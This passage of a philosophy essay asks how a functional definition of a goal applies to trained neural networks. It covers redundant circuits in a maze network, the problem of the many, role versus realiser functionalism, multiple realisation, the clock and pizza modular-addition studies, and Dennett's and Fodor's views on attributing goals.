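One such way is *supervaluation*, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every admissible choice of realiser, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. An admissible choice must take the realisers of the belief and the goal both from A or both from B, because a mixed pair does not realise the maze theory.

| Statement about the original network | Choosing A | Choosing B | Verdict |
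|---|---|---|---|
| It has the goal of reaching the cheese. | true | true | true |
| The goal is A's weights. | true | false | neither |
| The goal is A's weights or B's weights. | true | true | true |
| Exactly one set of weights is the goal. | true | true | true |
| Ablating the goal would stop the mouse finding the cheese. | false | false | false |

Most of these verdicts are attractive. The network keeps its goal, and the researcher's claim to have found it in A's weights is neither simply right nor simply wrong. The experiment would also lead us to expect the last line, since the mouse still finds the cheese more than 90% of the time whichever circuit she ablates.

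The fourth line is harder to accept. On each choice, exactly one set of weights is the goal, so the rule makes "exactly one set of weights is the goal" true, even though two circuits do the same job and share no weights. A supervaluationist can explain that the statement is about how the word "goal" works, not how many mechanisms there are. But an engineer who hears it will naturally, and wrongly, expect one round of editing to be enough.

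### Treating A and B as one state

One way to avoid choosing is to say that the goal is A's weights and B's weights together. Lewis does something similar with two mechanical calculators of the same design. Each puts the amount it carries into a register, and a switch selects which register it uses. Suppose the switches are set differently in the two machines. Lewis advises us to say that carrying seventeen is, in both machines, a state of the register that the switch selects, rather than a state of register A in one and of register B in the other. Equivalently, it is a state of a part of the machine large enough to include the switch and both registers.

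He wants to avoid distinguishing between machines when a common description fits them. The same approach would work inside a single network with a backup circuit, with the later layers as the switch. If the later layers average the two results instead of switching between them, the average can be the belief and the two sets of weights together can be the goal. This pair satisfies all three clauses of the maze theory. It also fits the ablation results, because success falls from 96% to 11% when the researcher disables A and B together, as expected if this removes the goal.

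A's pair and B's pair still satisfy the theory, so it now has three realisations instead of two. To make the combined state the only realiser, we need a rule that excludes its parts, and the obvious rules don't work. Choosing the largest state that fits would include idle activations and perhaps the whole network. Choosing the smallest group of parts that can steer the mouse would select A or B alone. If we choose the smallest group whose removal stops the mouse, many small groups would qualify, because each circuit works in stages and disabling one stage of A and one stage of B would be enough.

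A more complicated rule gives the right answer. A group of parts is *lean* if it can steer the mouse to the cheese with the help of the later layers, but could no longer do so if it lost any of its parts. The realiser is then everything that belongs to at least one lean group. If A and B are both lean, the rule counts A and B together as the realiser and leaves out the idle activations, because no lean group contains them.

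This secures a unique realiser but makes uniqueness trivial. Whenever anything steers the mouse, there is exactly one collection of all the parts that belong to lean groups, however many separate mechanisms it contains. We therefore cannot use this rule to tell whether a goal has one mechanism behind it or two. The rule also does not fit how we think about the house with two thermostats and one boiler. If somebody turns one dial down to 15 degrees, the other thermostat still keeps the room at 20. Since we can change one setting without changing the other, it is more natural to count two settings than one setting in two places.

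### One neuron fewer

So far, a network with a single circuit has seemed to avoid this problem. In the original network with B ablated, only A steers the mouse. We have been treating A's weights as one item, but suppose that A consists of 300 neurons, each computing one activation with its own weights. The success rate is 94.0% with all 300 neurons, and it stays between 93.8% and 94.1% when the researcher ablates any single one.

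The remaining 299 neurons are evidently enough, and they were already there before she ablated anything. Their weights stayed the same from picture to picture, made the circuit's result follow the cheese, and so fitted the role of the goal about as well as the weights of all 300 did. There are 300 ways to leave out one neuron. If the circuit can also spare any two, there are another 44,850 candidates, or 45,151 in total with the whole circuit. If the realiser must be strictly unique, "the goal" then refers to nothing, even in a network with one circuit. The same reasoning applies to the hunger neurons of a real mouse, and to any goal whose realiser has many small parts, so a strict uniqueness clause threatens to leave no system with a goal.

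This is a version of the *problem of the many*, which Peter Unger set out in 1980. Lewis explains it in *Many, but Almost One* (1993) with the example of a cloud. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually at the edges, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. If they all count, there are many clouds where we thought there was one, and if each rules out the others, there is no cloud. Lewis also gives the example of a cat, Tibbles, alone on a mat. For each of a thousand hairs, there is something that consists of all of Tibbles except that hair, so there are 1,001 candidates, including the whole cat. Jones notes in *Too Many Cats* (2010) that Unger drew his conclusion about thinkers as well as cats and clouds.

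The near-copies argument needs only one step, which is to ask which of many nearly identical collections, all present at once, the word names. It is easy to confuse with a *sorites*, in which we would remove neurons one by one, insisting that no single loss could destroy the circuit, until nothing was left. Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, warns against reading a later argument of his in that way.

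Lewis proposed in 1972 that a term names the nearest realisation if no other is equally near. A defender of strict uniqueness could use this rule to argue that "the goal" names the complete circuit, since it perhaps fits the role slightly better than its near-copies. But in the experiment, some neurons slightly lowered the success rate and others slightly raised it. With 1,000 mazes, a tenth of a percentage point is a single maze, and it would be strange if the result in one maze determined which collection of weights "the goal" named.

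Another option is to accept the result and say that no system has goals. *The Problem of the Many*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, calls the corresponding claim about clouds profoundly counterintuitive and points out that it also creates a problem for naming, since if nothing is a cloud, we may be unable to pick anything out as "that cloud". The problem would be at least as serious for a functional definition, which can name things only by describing their roles. If a description never fits exactly one thing, the definition never succeeds in naming anything.

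López de Sa (2014), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, describes two solutions that Lewis offered and regarded as complementary. One uses supervaluation again, and holds that only one of the candidates is a cat but that it is indeterminate which. Every admissible interpretation of "cat" selects a single candidate, so "there is just one cat on the mat" is true on all of them. That result is welcome here because it avoids crediting a small circuit with 45,151 goals. McKinnon (2002), in *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, nevertheless argues that supervaluation does not solve the problem adequately.

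On the other solution, all the candidates are cats, but they are almost identical and so almost one. Hawley explains in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent* that sharing parts is a form of partial identity. López de Sa argues against the supervaluationist solution and defends this one as sufficient on its own. In ordinary counting, we would count two "cats" that differ by a hair as one.

This second idea is especially useful for goals because it treats the two kinds of case differently. The complete circuit A and a near-copy with one neuron missing share 299 neurons, so we can count them as one for nearly any purpose. A and B share no neurons, so they count as two. We could therefore relax the uniqueness clause to require exactly one realisation, counting those that overlap almost completely as one. A network with only circuit A active would then meet the requirement, but one with both A and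 B active would still fail it.

The relaxed clause leaves open how much overlap is enough, and two circuits that shared half their neurons would be a hard case. Lewis would probably accept this vagueness, since he expects some in any interesting analysis. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, philosophers have not even settled whether the solution to the underlying puzzle should come from metaphysics, the philosophy of language or logic. But the relaxed clause depends only on the assumption that we may ignore tiny differences when we count, which seems safe enough.

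### When some state or other is enough

All these answers take for granted that "the goal" names a realiser, if it names anything. This is *realiser functionalism*, the view that a mental term names whatever state plays the role. *Role functionalism* says instead that the term names the property of having some state or other that plays the role. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, gives the definition for a psychological theory T with n mental terms, of which the seventeenth is "pain":

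being in pain = being an x such that ∃F₁…∃Fₙ [T(F₁…Fₙ, i₁, etc., o₁, etc.) & x is in F₁₇].

Here F₁ to Fₙ are variables that stand in for the mental terms, i₁ and so on are inputs such as sitting on a tack, and o₁ and so on are outputs such as saying "ouch". The maze theory has only two mental terms. If we leave its inputs and outputs unwritten, the two kinds of definition look like this:

- realiser functionalism (Lewis): ⟨b, g⟩ = ιx T[x], so b and g name something only if ∃!x T[x];
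- role functionalism: having the goal of reaching the cheese = being a system s such that ∃F₁∃F₂ (T[F₁, F₂] & s has F₂).

The uniqueness requirement came from the ι, which means "the", and from the exclamation mark in ∃!. The role functionalist's definition has only ∃, which means "there is at least one", so it is still true when A and B are both active and two pairs of states satisfy it. The 45,150 near-copies of A don't make it false either.

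Block's simpler example is *dormitivity*, the power to cause sleep. A pill is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep, such as containing phenobarbital or diazepam. A pill that contained both would still be dormitive, and we wouldn't need to find out which drug the word "dormitivity" referred to.

The word "some" removes the uniqueness clause. Appealing to a shared property would not be enough on its own. Lewis also recognises a property common to everyone in pain, but he defines it as the property of being in *the* state that occupies the role of pain for one's kind. This "the" fails when two states occupy the role, just as the original "the" did.

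Role functionalism raises a doubt about whether goals cause behaviour. We want to say that the mouse turns left because of the network's goal. But in Lewis's view, the property of having some state or other that plays a role can't play that role. It is a long and miscellaneous disjunction of states, such as having A's weights, having B's weights, or having a dial in a certain position. If we treat this property as a cause too, we count the same causes twice. Lewis compares it to saying that some meat fried in Footscray, a suburb of Melbourne, cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. The frying cooked the meat, and being one or the other added nothing. In the maze network, A and B already produce the moves, so the role property also seems to add nothing. Lewis thinks it absurd to say that mental states cause nothing, so he concludes that the mental term must name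 the realiser.

Block believes that role properties have effects, and contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim asks whether a role property has any causal powers beyond those of its realisers. If it has none, then on a sparse view of properties, having the role property is no further fact beyond having the realiser.

The ablation experiment gives the role functionalist a reply. Removing A's weights lowers success by 3 points, but removing every state that plays the role lowers it by 85. The mouse's success therefore depends much more on the network having some such state than on its having A's weights in particular. The role property better explains why the mouse still finds the cheese after losing either circuit, which is a good reason to treat that property as relevant to what the mouse does. This does not quite answer Lewis, who can say that particular weights and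 activations produce every move on any given run.

Lewis calls the disagreement superficial. Both sides accept that there is a realiser and that there is a property of having one, and they differ over which of these the mental term names. The role functionalist's reading is simpler for someone who only wants to say that the network has the goal of reaching cheese, and it holds however many internal states fill the role. But it doesn't help anyone change the goal, because the only way to alter the property of having some weights or other is to alter particular weights. In the original network, that means altering both A and B.

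## The same goal realised differently in different systems

Circuits A and B belong to a single network. A second network, trained from different random initial weights, might also learn to find the cheese, but with different final weights. A living mouse would find it using nerve cells. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over whether a mental term can name an internal state that varies this much between systems.

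### One kind for all systems, or one state in each

In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that each mental state is a single kind of brain state. Such a theory has to find one physical state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any possible extraterrestrials are in when, and only when, they are in pain. Putnam thought that one clear counterexample would sink it, such as hunger in a mammal and in an octopus. We can set out his argument as follows:

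1. Mice and octopuses both get hungry.
2. The state that plays the role of hunger in a mouse is of a different physical kind from the state that plays it in an octopus.
3. If hunger were a single physical kind, every hungry animal would be in a state of that kind.
4. So hunger is not a single physical kind.

Jerry Fodor drew a wider conclusion in "Special Sciences" (1974). Economists have laws about money, but people have paid with shells, banknotes and cheques, and no law of physics treats these as one kind of thing. Fodor thought psychology might also have laws of its own that nobody could restate as laws of physics.

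Neither argument concerns the number of realisers inside one system. Suppose K stands for a kind of state, s for a system that has the goal, and x for a particular state of that system. There are then two claims to consider, where ∀ means "for every":

- one kind for all systems: ∃K ∀s (a state of kind K realises the goal in s);
- one realiser in each system: ∀s ∃!x (x realises the goal in s).

Putnam argues against the claim that a mental state has the same kind of realiser in every system, but Lewis's uniqueness clause requires only that it have exactly one realiser within each system. Neither claim implies the other. The mechanical and electronic thermostats have different kinds of realiser, though each has only one. If every house on a street had two identical thermostats, the kind of realiser would be the same throughout, but each house would have two. So someone who accepts everything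 Putnam said about octopuses can still hold that exactly one state realises hunger in each octopus.

### The madman and the Martian

Lewis accepted that "hunger" might name one state in mice and another in octopuses. In a 1969 review of Putnam's paper, he compared this to a lottery, where the winning number may be 137 one week and 17 the next but is still a number each time.

Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) adds a harder case. A Martian's pain has the same causes and effects as ours, but his mind is hydraulic, and the state that plays this causal role is the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman is human and has the same brain state as other people in pain, but in him it has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He does not want to be rid of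 it. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, although the Martian lacks the brain state that realises pain in us and the madman's brain state does not play pain's usual causal role in him.

He did this by defining roles relative to populations. In the definition Elliott quotes, a state occupies a role for a population if, "with few exceptions", it has the right sorts of causes and effects whenever a member is in it. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that occupies the pain role for humans, even though he is one of the exceptions. The Martian is in pain because his state occupies the pain role for Martians.

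The choice of population therefore matters. Lewis gave four considerations: (1) perhaps the population should be ours, since "pain" is our word; (2) it should include the individual in question; (3) that individual should preferably not be exceptional in it; and (4) it should be a natural kind, such as a species. All but (3) favour humanity for the madman, and all but (1) favour Martians for the Martian. When the considerations conflict more evenly, Lewis allowed that there may be no fact about which population is right.

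Lewis seems to have expected the realiser to stay the same within one person. In a postscript added in *Philosophical Papers* (Lewis 1983), he says that part of pain's role is to let us recognise it when it comes again, and explains that he means the same realiser of the same role.

### Swapping members of a large population

Elliott objects that a definition allowing a few exceptions does not determine which individuals are the exceptions. His example has six mice with five neurons each. The first mouse has five neurons of type a, the second has four of type a and one of type b, and so on to the sixth, which has five of type b. Mice with mostly a-type neurons behave one way, and mice with mostly b-type neurons another. On our theory of mice, two mental states, Mₐ and M_b, typically cause these two kinds of behaviour.

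On the obvious interpretation, mice 1, 2 and 3 are in Mₐ and the others are in M_b. But suppose "few exceptions" means at most one in each group. We can swap mice 3 and 6, so that 1, 2 and 6 are in Mₐ and 3, 4 and 5 are in M_b. Each group now has one member that behaves oddly, which the definition allows. Mouse 3 is now an atypical member of M_b rather than a typical member of Mₐ. We can do the same with any of the mice, so it is indeterminate which state each mouse is in.

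Swapping two members of a large population makes almost no difference to what is typical of it. Elliott calculates that if a New Yorker and a resident of Los Angeles who differ in height by two feet changed places, the average height would change by about 70 nanometres in New York and 150 in Los Angeles. Suppose that Lennie is in the brain state P, which we take to be pain, and George is not. We can define a state P′ that is like P except that George counts as being in it and Lennie doesn't. P′ occupies the role of pain in the human population as well as P does, so there is no fact about whether Lennie or George is in pain. The same reasoning applies to nearly any pair of people and any mental state.

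Using a smaller population would bring back other problems. Suppose P causes the usual effects of some mental state in Lennie and George, but not in Slim. If a scientist secretly cloned Slim a dozen times, P would no longer typically cause those effects, but Lennie's mental state surely would not change. Elliott thinks this is one good reason to count people in similar possible situations as well as actual people, as Lewis did, which makes the population enormous.

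Elliott considers two repairs. The first is to prefer the interpretation with the fewest exceptions, but then we could always redraw the states to leave the madman out, and nobody could have mad pain. The second is to prefer the interpretation that uses the most natural states. This rules out P′, but it helps only if brains have natural states that fit the roles. It also requires an account of what makes one state more natural than another, which Elliott doubts anyone will easily supply. He thinks the problem requires functionalists to refine their view but does not refute it.

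### Which population a trained model belongs to

Neither Lewis nor Elliott discusses neural networks, so we have to extrapolate their views to a trained model. There are at least three candidates for the model's population.

The first consists of *copies*. A company can run the same weights on thousands of computers at once, and each copy will respond identically to the same input, apart from any deliberate randomness. If a circuit steers one copy towards cheese, it steers them all that way, so no copy can be an exception like the madman unless its hardware malfunctions. Copies also make Elliott's swap easier to resist, because we can require exact duplicates in the same surroundings to have the same goals. We then cannot reclassify one copy without reclassifying all the others.

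Another candidate is the set of *training runs* that use the same design and training data but start from different random weights. This is closer to a species, since its members share a construction and history but differ in detail. It also has the problem of Slim's clones. If researchers trained a thousand more networks and most of them turned out differently, what is typical would change, but the goal of the original network should not. Elliott's remedy is to count possible members, which researchers can sample here by changing the random starting weights.

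*Checkpoints* are versions of the weights saved at different stages of one training run. They make a poor population for deciding what is typical, because the answer would depend on how often the researcher saved the weights at each stage. If she saved them every hundred steps early on and every ten thousand steps later, most of the versions would be early ones. An early checkpoint can still resemble the madman, in that it has a state without the state's usual effects. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes small networks that learned a kind of arithmetic. At some checkpoints the networks could not yet do sums outside their training data, but the researchers extracted a pattern from the weights, built idealised networks from it, and got substantial accuracy. The state that would later let the original networks do these sums was already partly present.

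We could also ignore populations and ask only what a state does in this particular network. A network then could not have a goal whose realiser has none of the usual effects in it. That seems acceptable, because we can cover many of the cases that motivated Lewis by considering what a state would do if the network were intact. For example, a researcher might disconnect the maze network's output, much as an injury might paralyse a person. Circuit A would still steer the mouse if she reconnected the output, and she can test this, which is rarely possible with a brain. For a trained model, it therefore seems better to apply the uniqueness clause to one set of weights at a time.

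### Jade, brains and corkscrews

If the goal of reaching cheese has a different realiser in each system, it may not be a single subject for science. Jaegwon Kim argued along these lines in 1992, using the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples we have tested are jadeite, our results give no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so they don't support a law about jade. Kim thought pain would be like this if its realisers were as varied as Fodor supposed. Human pain and octopus pain could then each have a science, but no single science would cover pain in general.

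One reply is that evolution and training select for effects, whereas geology doesn't. Two networks that have learned the same mazes will both tend to reach the cheese, whatever is inside them, so facts about their success should carry over, but facts about how they fail may not. If ablating a certain circuit makes one network head for a corner, we have little reason to expect the same in a network that works differently. Kim's argument therefore seems stronger against general claims about networks' internals than against those about what networks achieve. It doesn't affect Lewis's position, since he already identifies pain with different states in different species.

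Other critics question premise 2. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely use results from one species to learn about another, which would make little sense if the realisers varied as much as Putnam thought. They also accused philosophers of a double standard, describing hunger so broadly that a human and an octopus can share it, but brains so finely that almost any difference counts as a different realiser. If we described both at the same level of detail, many of the standard examples of one mental state with different realisers would disappear.

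The first point has limited force. Mice and monkeys have similar brains partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor, which tells us little about octopuses and nothing about machines. The point about detail is more serious, because a defender of Putnam has to explain why the differences between two realisers matter.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro develop this demand in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They think that some things are multiply realised, but fewer than philosophers have assumed, because the realisers must differ in ways that affect how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not realise the role differently, since both metals contribute the same stiffness. A corkscrew with two winged levers and one with a single lever are better candidates for multiple realisation. By this test, two maze networks do not realise the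 goal differently if their circuits differ only in the order in which the neurons are listed. The mechanical and electronic thermostats do seem to realise their goal differently, since bending metal and comparing stored numbers are different ways of controlling when the heat switches on.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have looked for differences of this kind in networks that learned *modular addition*, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock with hours from 0 to 11, for instance, 8 + 6 = 2. Modular addition is an ability and not a goal, but we can define it by its role in the same way, and the networks are small enough to inspect closely.

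Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found a procedure in such networks that Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*:

1. Place the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k is the *frequency*, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
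2. Add the angles, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

On the ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

The second procedure, the *pizza*, has the same first step but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The pairs 5 and 9, and 0 and 2, also add up to 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 7 and that of the second towards 1, on the opposite side of the clock, so all three midpoints are on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and the areas closest to the lines look like slices of pizza. To get the answer, the network in effect doubles the midpoint's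 angle. Doubling 210°, the position of 7, gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2. Doubling 30°, the position of 1, also gives 60°.

The clock procedure requires the network to multiply, which it can do through *attention*, a mechanism that adjusts how much each part of the input contributes. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary layers can compute these easily. Its final score is

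|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor on the left shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On the ordinary clock, 10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 0, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, so the procedure gives the same result for both sums.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention they had held constant. When they isolated its circles one at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with normal attention did not have the weakness. As they strengthened the attention from one network to the next, the networks changed sharply from pizza to clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and some arranged them in a line.

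A single network can also run several pizzas in parallel, with different frequencies. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4% (a footnote gives 99.7% for its three main pizzas). Unlike the duplicate circuits A and B, these pizzas make up for each other's mistakes, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

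If this account is right, the two networks pass Polger and Shapiro's test, because they differ in how they add. They also illustrate Kim's worry, since someone who had studied only pizza networks would wrongly expect every network to perform worse on opposite numbers.

### One algorithm or two

Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the networks have more in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a common strategy based on the *Chinese Remainder Theorem*, which says that we can often identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 10 = 8 on a 12-hour clock. If we know only that the answer leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, it could be 0, 4 or 8. If we also know that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 8.

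This does not work directly with 59, which is a prime number, so the networks use looser lists. A neuron with frequency 5 on the ordinary clock might respond most strongly to 0, a little less to 5 and 7, and less again to 2 and 10. Neurons with other frequencies favour other lists, and the network picks the answer with the most support. If it uses m frequencies f₁ to fₘ on a clock with n hours, we can write the support for c as

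h(c) = Σ cos(2πfᵢ(c − a − b)/n), adding over i = 1 to m.

Every term equals 1 at the right answer, while the terms at a wrong answer usually differ and partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of n, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They compare the shared strategy to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza can be different circuits that carry out the same algorithm.

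Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ. They examined the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at all the neurons with a given frequency together. Both networks had the flat disc of midpoints that was supposed to identify a pizza circuit. They conclude from hundreds of other networks that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Yet the two published networks' scores still depended on the distance between a and b to very different degrees, by Zhong and colleagues' measure. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much two circuits must differ before we count them as two kinds.

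If an algorithm is defined too abstractly, all successful networks trivially share it. They all "compute the remainder of a + b", including one that memorised all 3,481 sums. The strategy McCracken and colleagues describe excludes a memorised table, which would not need neurons with wave-like responses. But they acknowledge that any neuron with such a response satisfies their definition of a loose list, so most of the evidence for a shared algorithm comes from finding these neurons in so many networks.

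### Counting realisers at different levels

The number of realisers within one network also depends on the level of description. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-neuron network to add on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron settled on one of 11 frequencies. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels out across the neurons, as in a majority vote.

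| What we count as one thing | Number in the network with 512 neurons | Are the clock and pizza networks alike? |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron with its weights | 512 | no |
| all the neurons with one frequency | 11 | no (Zhong and colleagues) or yes (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| the whole procedure | 1 | yes (McCracken and colleagues) |

The middle column changes because we group small parts into larger ones, and the last column changes because we ignore more of the differences between networks. Ignoring differences does not reduce the number of realisers inside one system, because circuits A and B would still be two circuits even if they worked identically.

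The definition of the role limits which level we can choose. If adding means getting nearly every sum right, one circle with 32.8% accuracy does not add, and only the circles together can be the realiser. If it means doing much better than guessing, which would be right about 1.7% of the time with 59 possible answers, each of the main circles may well qualify, in which case the network has several realisers. So a functional definition of a goal must specify how well a state has to play the role before we can count the states that play it.

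## Goals attributed without a separate internal state

Sometimes no part of a system is devoted to the goal that people attribute to it. The standard example is a chess program that Dennett (1981) describes in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a rival program criticised it by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

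The designer said "thinks", but the remark also credits the program with an aim. A hypothetical mechanism shows how a program could seem to have such an aim without an internal state devoted to it. Suppose the program scores each position by the pieces it has left and the number of squares they can reach, then picks the move that leads to the highest score. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares, more than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out early. The points for reachable squares also lead it to bring out the knights and bishops. The program has a scoring formula and a search procedure, but no instruction about when to move the queen.

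### Predicting a system from its goals

Dennett thinks the designer's remark was entirely appropriate. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a machine will do, which *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) illustrates with a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, we work out what its circuits will do from the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we expect it to calculate and weigh the possible moves, as its makers built it to do. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational opponent that accepts the goal and rules of chess, and we expect it to make a good move without needing to know anything about its program.

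Dennett then gives a definition of belief based on this kind of prediction, on which someone believes that snow is white if and only if we can predict their behaviour by attributing that belief to them. He admits that this looks circular, and compares it to describing computers as Turing machines, which are abstract computers defined by a table of states. Two very different devices are in the same Turing machine state if one system of description assigns that state to both and lets us predict what both do. We justify these descriptions by giving rules for applying them and showing that they predict well, without needing to find a physical feature that the devices share.

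We can extend the definition to goals by saying that a system s has goal G if and only if attributing G to s predicts s well. Role functionalism requires some internal state that plays G's role, but this definition mentions no internal state, so it needs no uniqueness clause. It does need a way to exclude silly attributions, because with enough ingenuity we can predict almost anything from some goal. *Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and it is easier to use Newton's laws directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while "it wants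 to win" is very short.

Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) makes this idea more exact. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Suppose we record 20,000 moves by the maze network's mouse, each of them up, down, left or right. A list needs two bits, or binary digits, for each move, which makes 40,000 bits. Now suppose that "it takes the shortest route to the cheese" predicts the right move 90% of the time, and that the other three directions are equally common among the exceptions. A code that uses its shortest sequences for the expected moves needs about

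0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(3/0.1) ≈ 0.63 bits per move,

or roughly 12,500 bits in all. Even with a few more bits to state the goal, attributing it shortens the record by more than two-thirds. Behavioural measures of goal-directedness rely on a similar comparison.

The record would shrink by about the same amount whether circuits A and B were both active or only one was. So on this view, neither redundancy nor the lack of a separate state counts against attributing the goal. But an engineer can't use this view, or role functionalism, to work out which part of the network to edit.

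Dennett still thinks the inside of a system matters. He says that if our brains were as homogeneous as jelly, we could not think. A system needs a lot of structure to behave so predictably, but that structure need not have a separate part for each belief or goal.

### Fodor's demand for representations

The chess program appears in "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett's review of a book by Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that having an attitude means having a certain computational relation to an internal formula. To want cheese, for example, a system needs a representation that means "I get cheese" and functions as a desire rather than a belief.

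In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor answers the chess example by insisting that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only if the system explicitly represents its content. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) explains how the content is meant to have effects. The structure of the internal formula reflects its meaning, and the system's processes respond to that structure. The formulas for "the cheese is left of the wall" and "the wall is left of the cheese" have the same parts in different arrangements, so they can have different effects.

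The main attraction of treating a goal as a separate internal state is that it makes sense of causal explanations. When we say that the mouse turned left because it wanted the cheese, we seem to be naming something that made it turn. A pattern in the mouse's moves can't have caused them, because the pattern consists of those moves. Dennett explains when we may attribute a goal, but it is less clear how a goal attributed in this way could cause anything.

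Fodor could accept that the chess program has a habit of bringing out its queen, but deny that a desire causes the habit. He also allows a system to follow some rules without representing them, as long as it represents the thoughts it applies the rules to. A calculator, for example, can add by the ordinary rules of arithmetic without storing a statement of them. The chess program could likewise bring out its queen without storing a rule for doing so.

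Dennett objects that we have far more beliefs than could be written down in our heads. Most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but few had thought about it before reading the example. Fodor answers that his theory is mainly about attitudes that take part in a process of thought, and a belief about zebras' overcoats has usually not done so.

Dennett also imagines a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's exactly, while Sally's program computes differently but produces equivalent results. If Mary believes some proposition p, Dennett concludes that both robots believe it too, because the attribution predicts the actions of all three equally well. Fodor can agree about Ruth, but he has to examine Sally's internal processes before deciding.

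Fodor's condition would be hard for the maze network to meet. Circuit A's result could count as a representation of where the cheese is, but A's weights don't obviously contain a representation of reaching it. The weights are more like a rule that the network follows without representing it. On this view, the network might have something like a belief about the cheese without a desire for it.

Fodor's condition requires at least one suitable internal state, but he has no reason to insist on a unique realiser. If a robot stored the formula "I get cheese" in two places and both copies influenced its moves, it would have the representation it needed.

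### Many beliefs in the same weights

A further argument starts from Fodor's picture of the attitudes but uses it to question whether they exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue as follows:

1. Our everyday psychology takes beliefs and desires to be states that are functionally discrete, have meanings and help cause behaviour.
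2. Certain neural networks contain no states that meet all three conditions.
3. So if our minds are networks of this kind, we have no beliefs or desires.

The view that there are no beliefs or desires is called *eliminativism*. Ramsey and colleagues argue only that eliminativism is true if human minds are such networks, and take no position on whether they are. Their argument mainly concerns beliefs, but they think it extends easily to other attitudes.

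To show what "functionally discrete" means, they give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We can easily understand how he could lose one belief and keep the rest. They also describe Alice, who wants to go to her office both to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could have been enough to make her go. According to everyday psychology, there is a fact about whether she went because of one, the other or both.

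The argument applies to networks that spread information over many weights and whose individual hidden units, the ones between input and output, have no clear meaning. It also assumes that these networks model thought itself rather than the machinery that carries out some more traditional kind of thinking.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences were true. Each sentence, such as "Dogs have fur" or "Fish have legs", was encoded as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. These digits went into 16 input units, which fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. The researchers trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones.

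The network has 68 weights, 64 on the connections into the hidden units and four on the connections into the output unit. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a *bias*, a number it adds to its total, which brings the count to 73. No part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur. Many of the 73 numbers contribute to each answer, and each number contributes to many answers.

Network B had the same design, but its training included a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional computer model of memory, we could point to the entry that stores the extra fact. But the two networks differed in many places throughout, and none of these differences corresponded to the fact about fish. Both networks could judge that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues thought the two shared no feature that both explained this and could be described by a theory of such networks.

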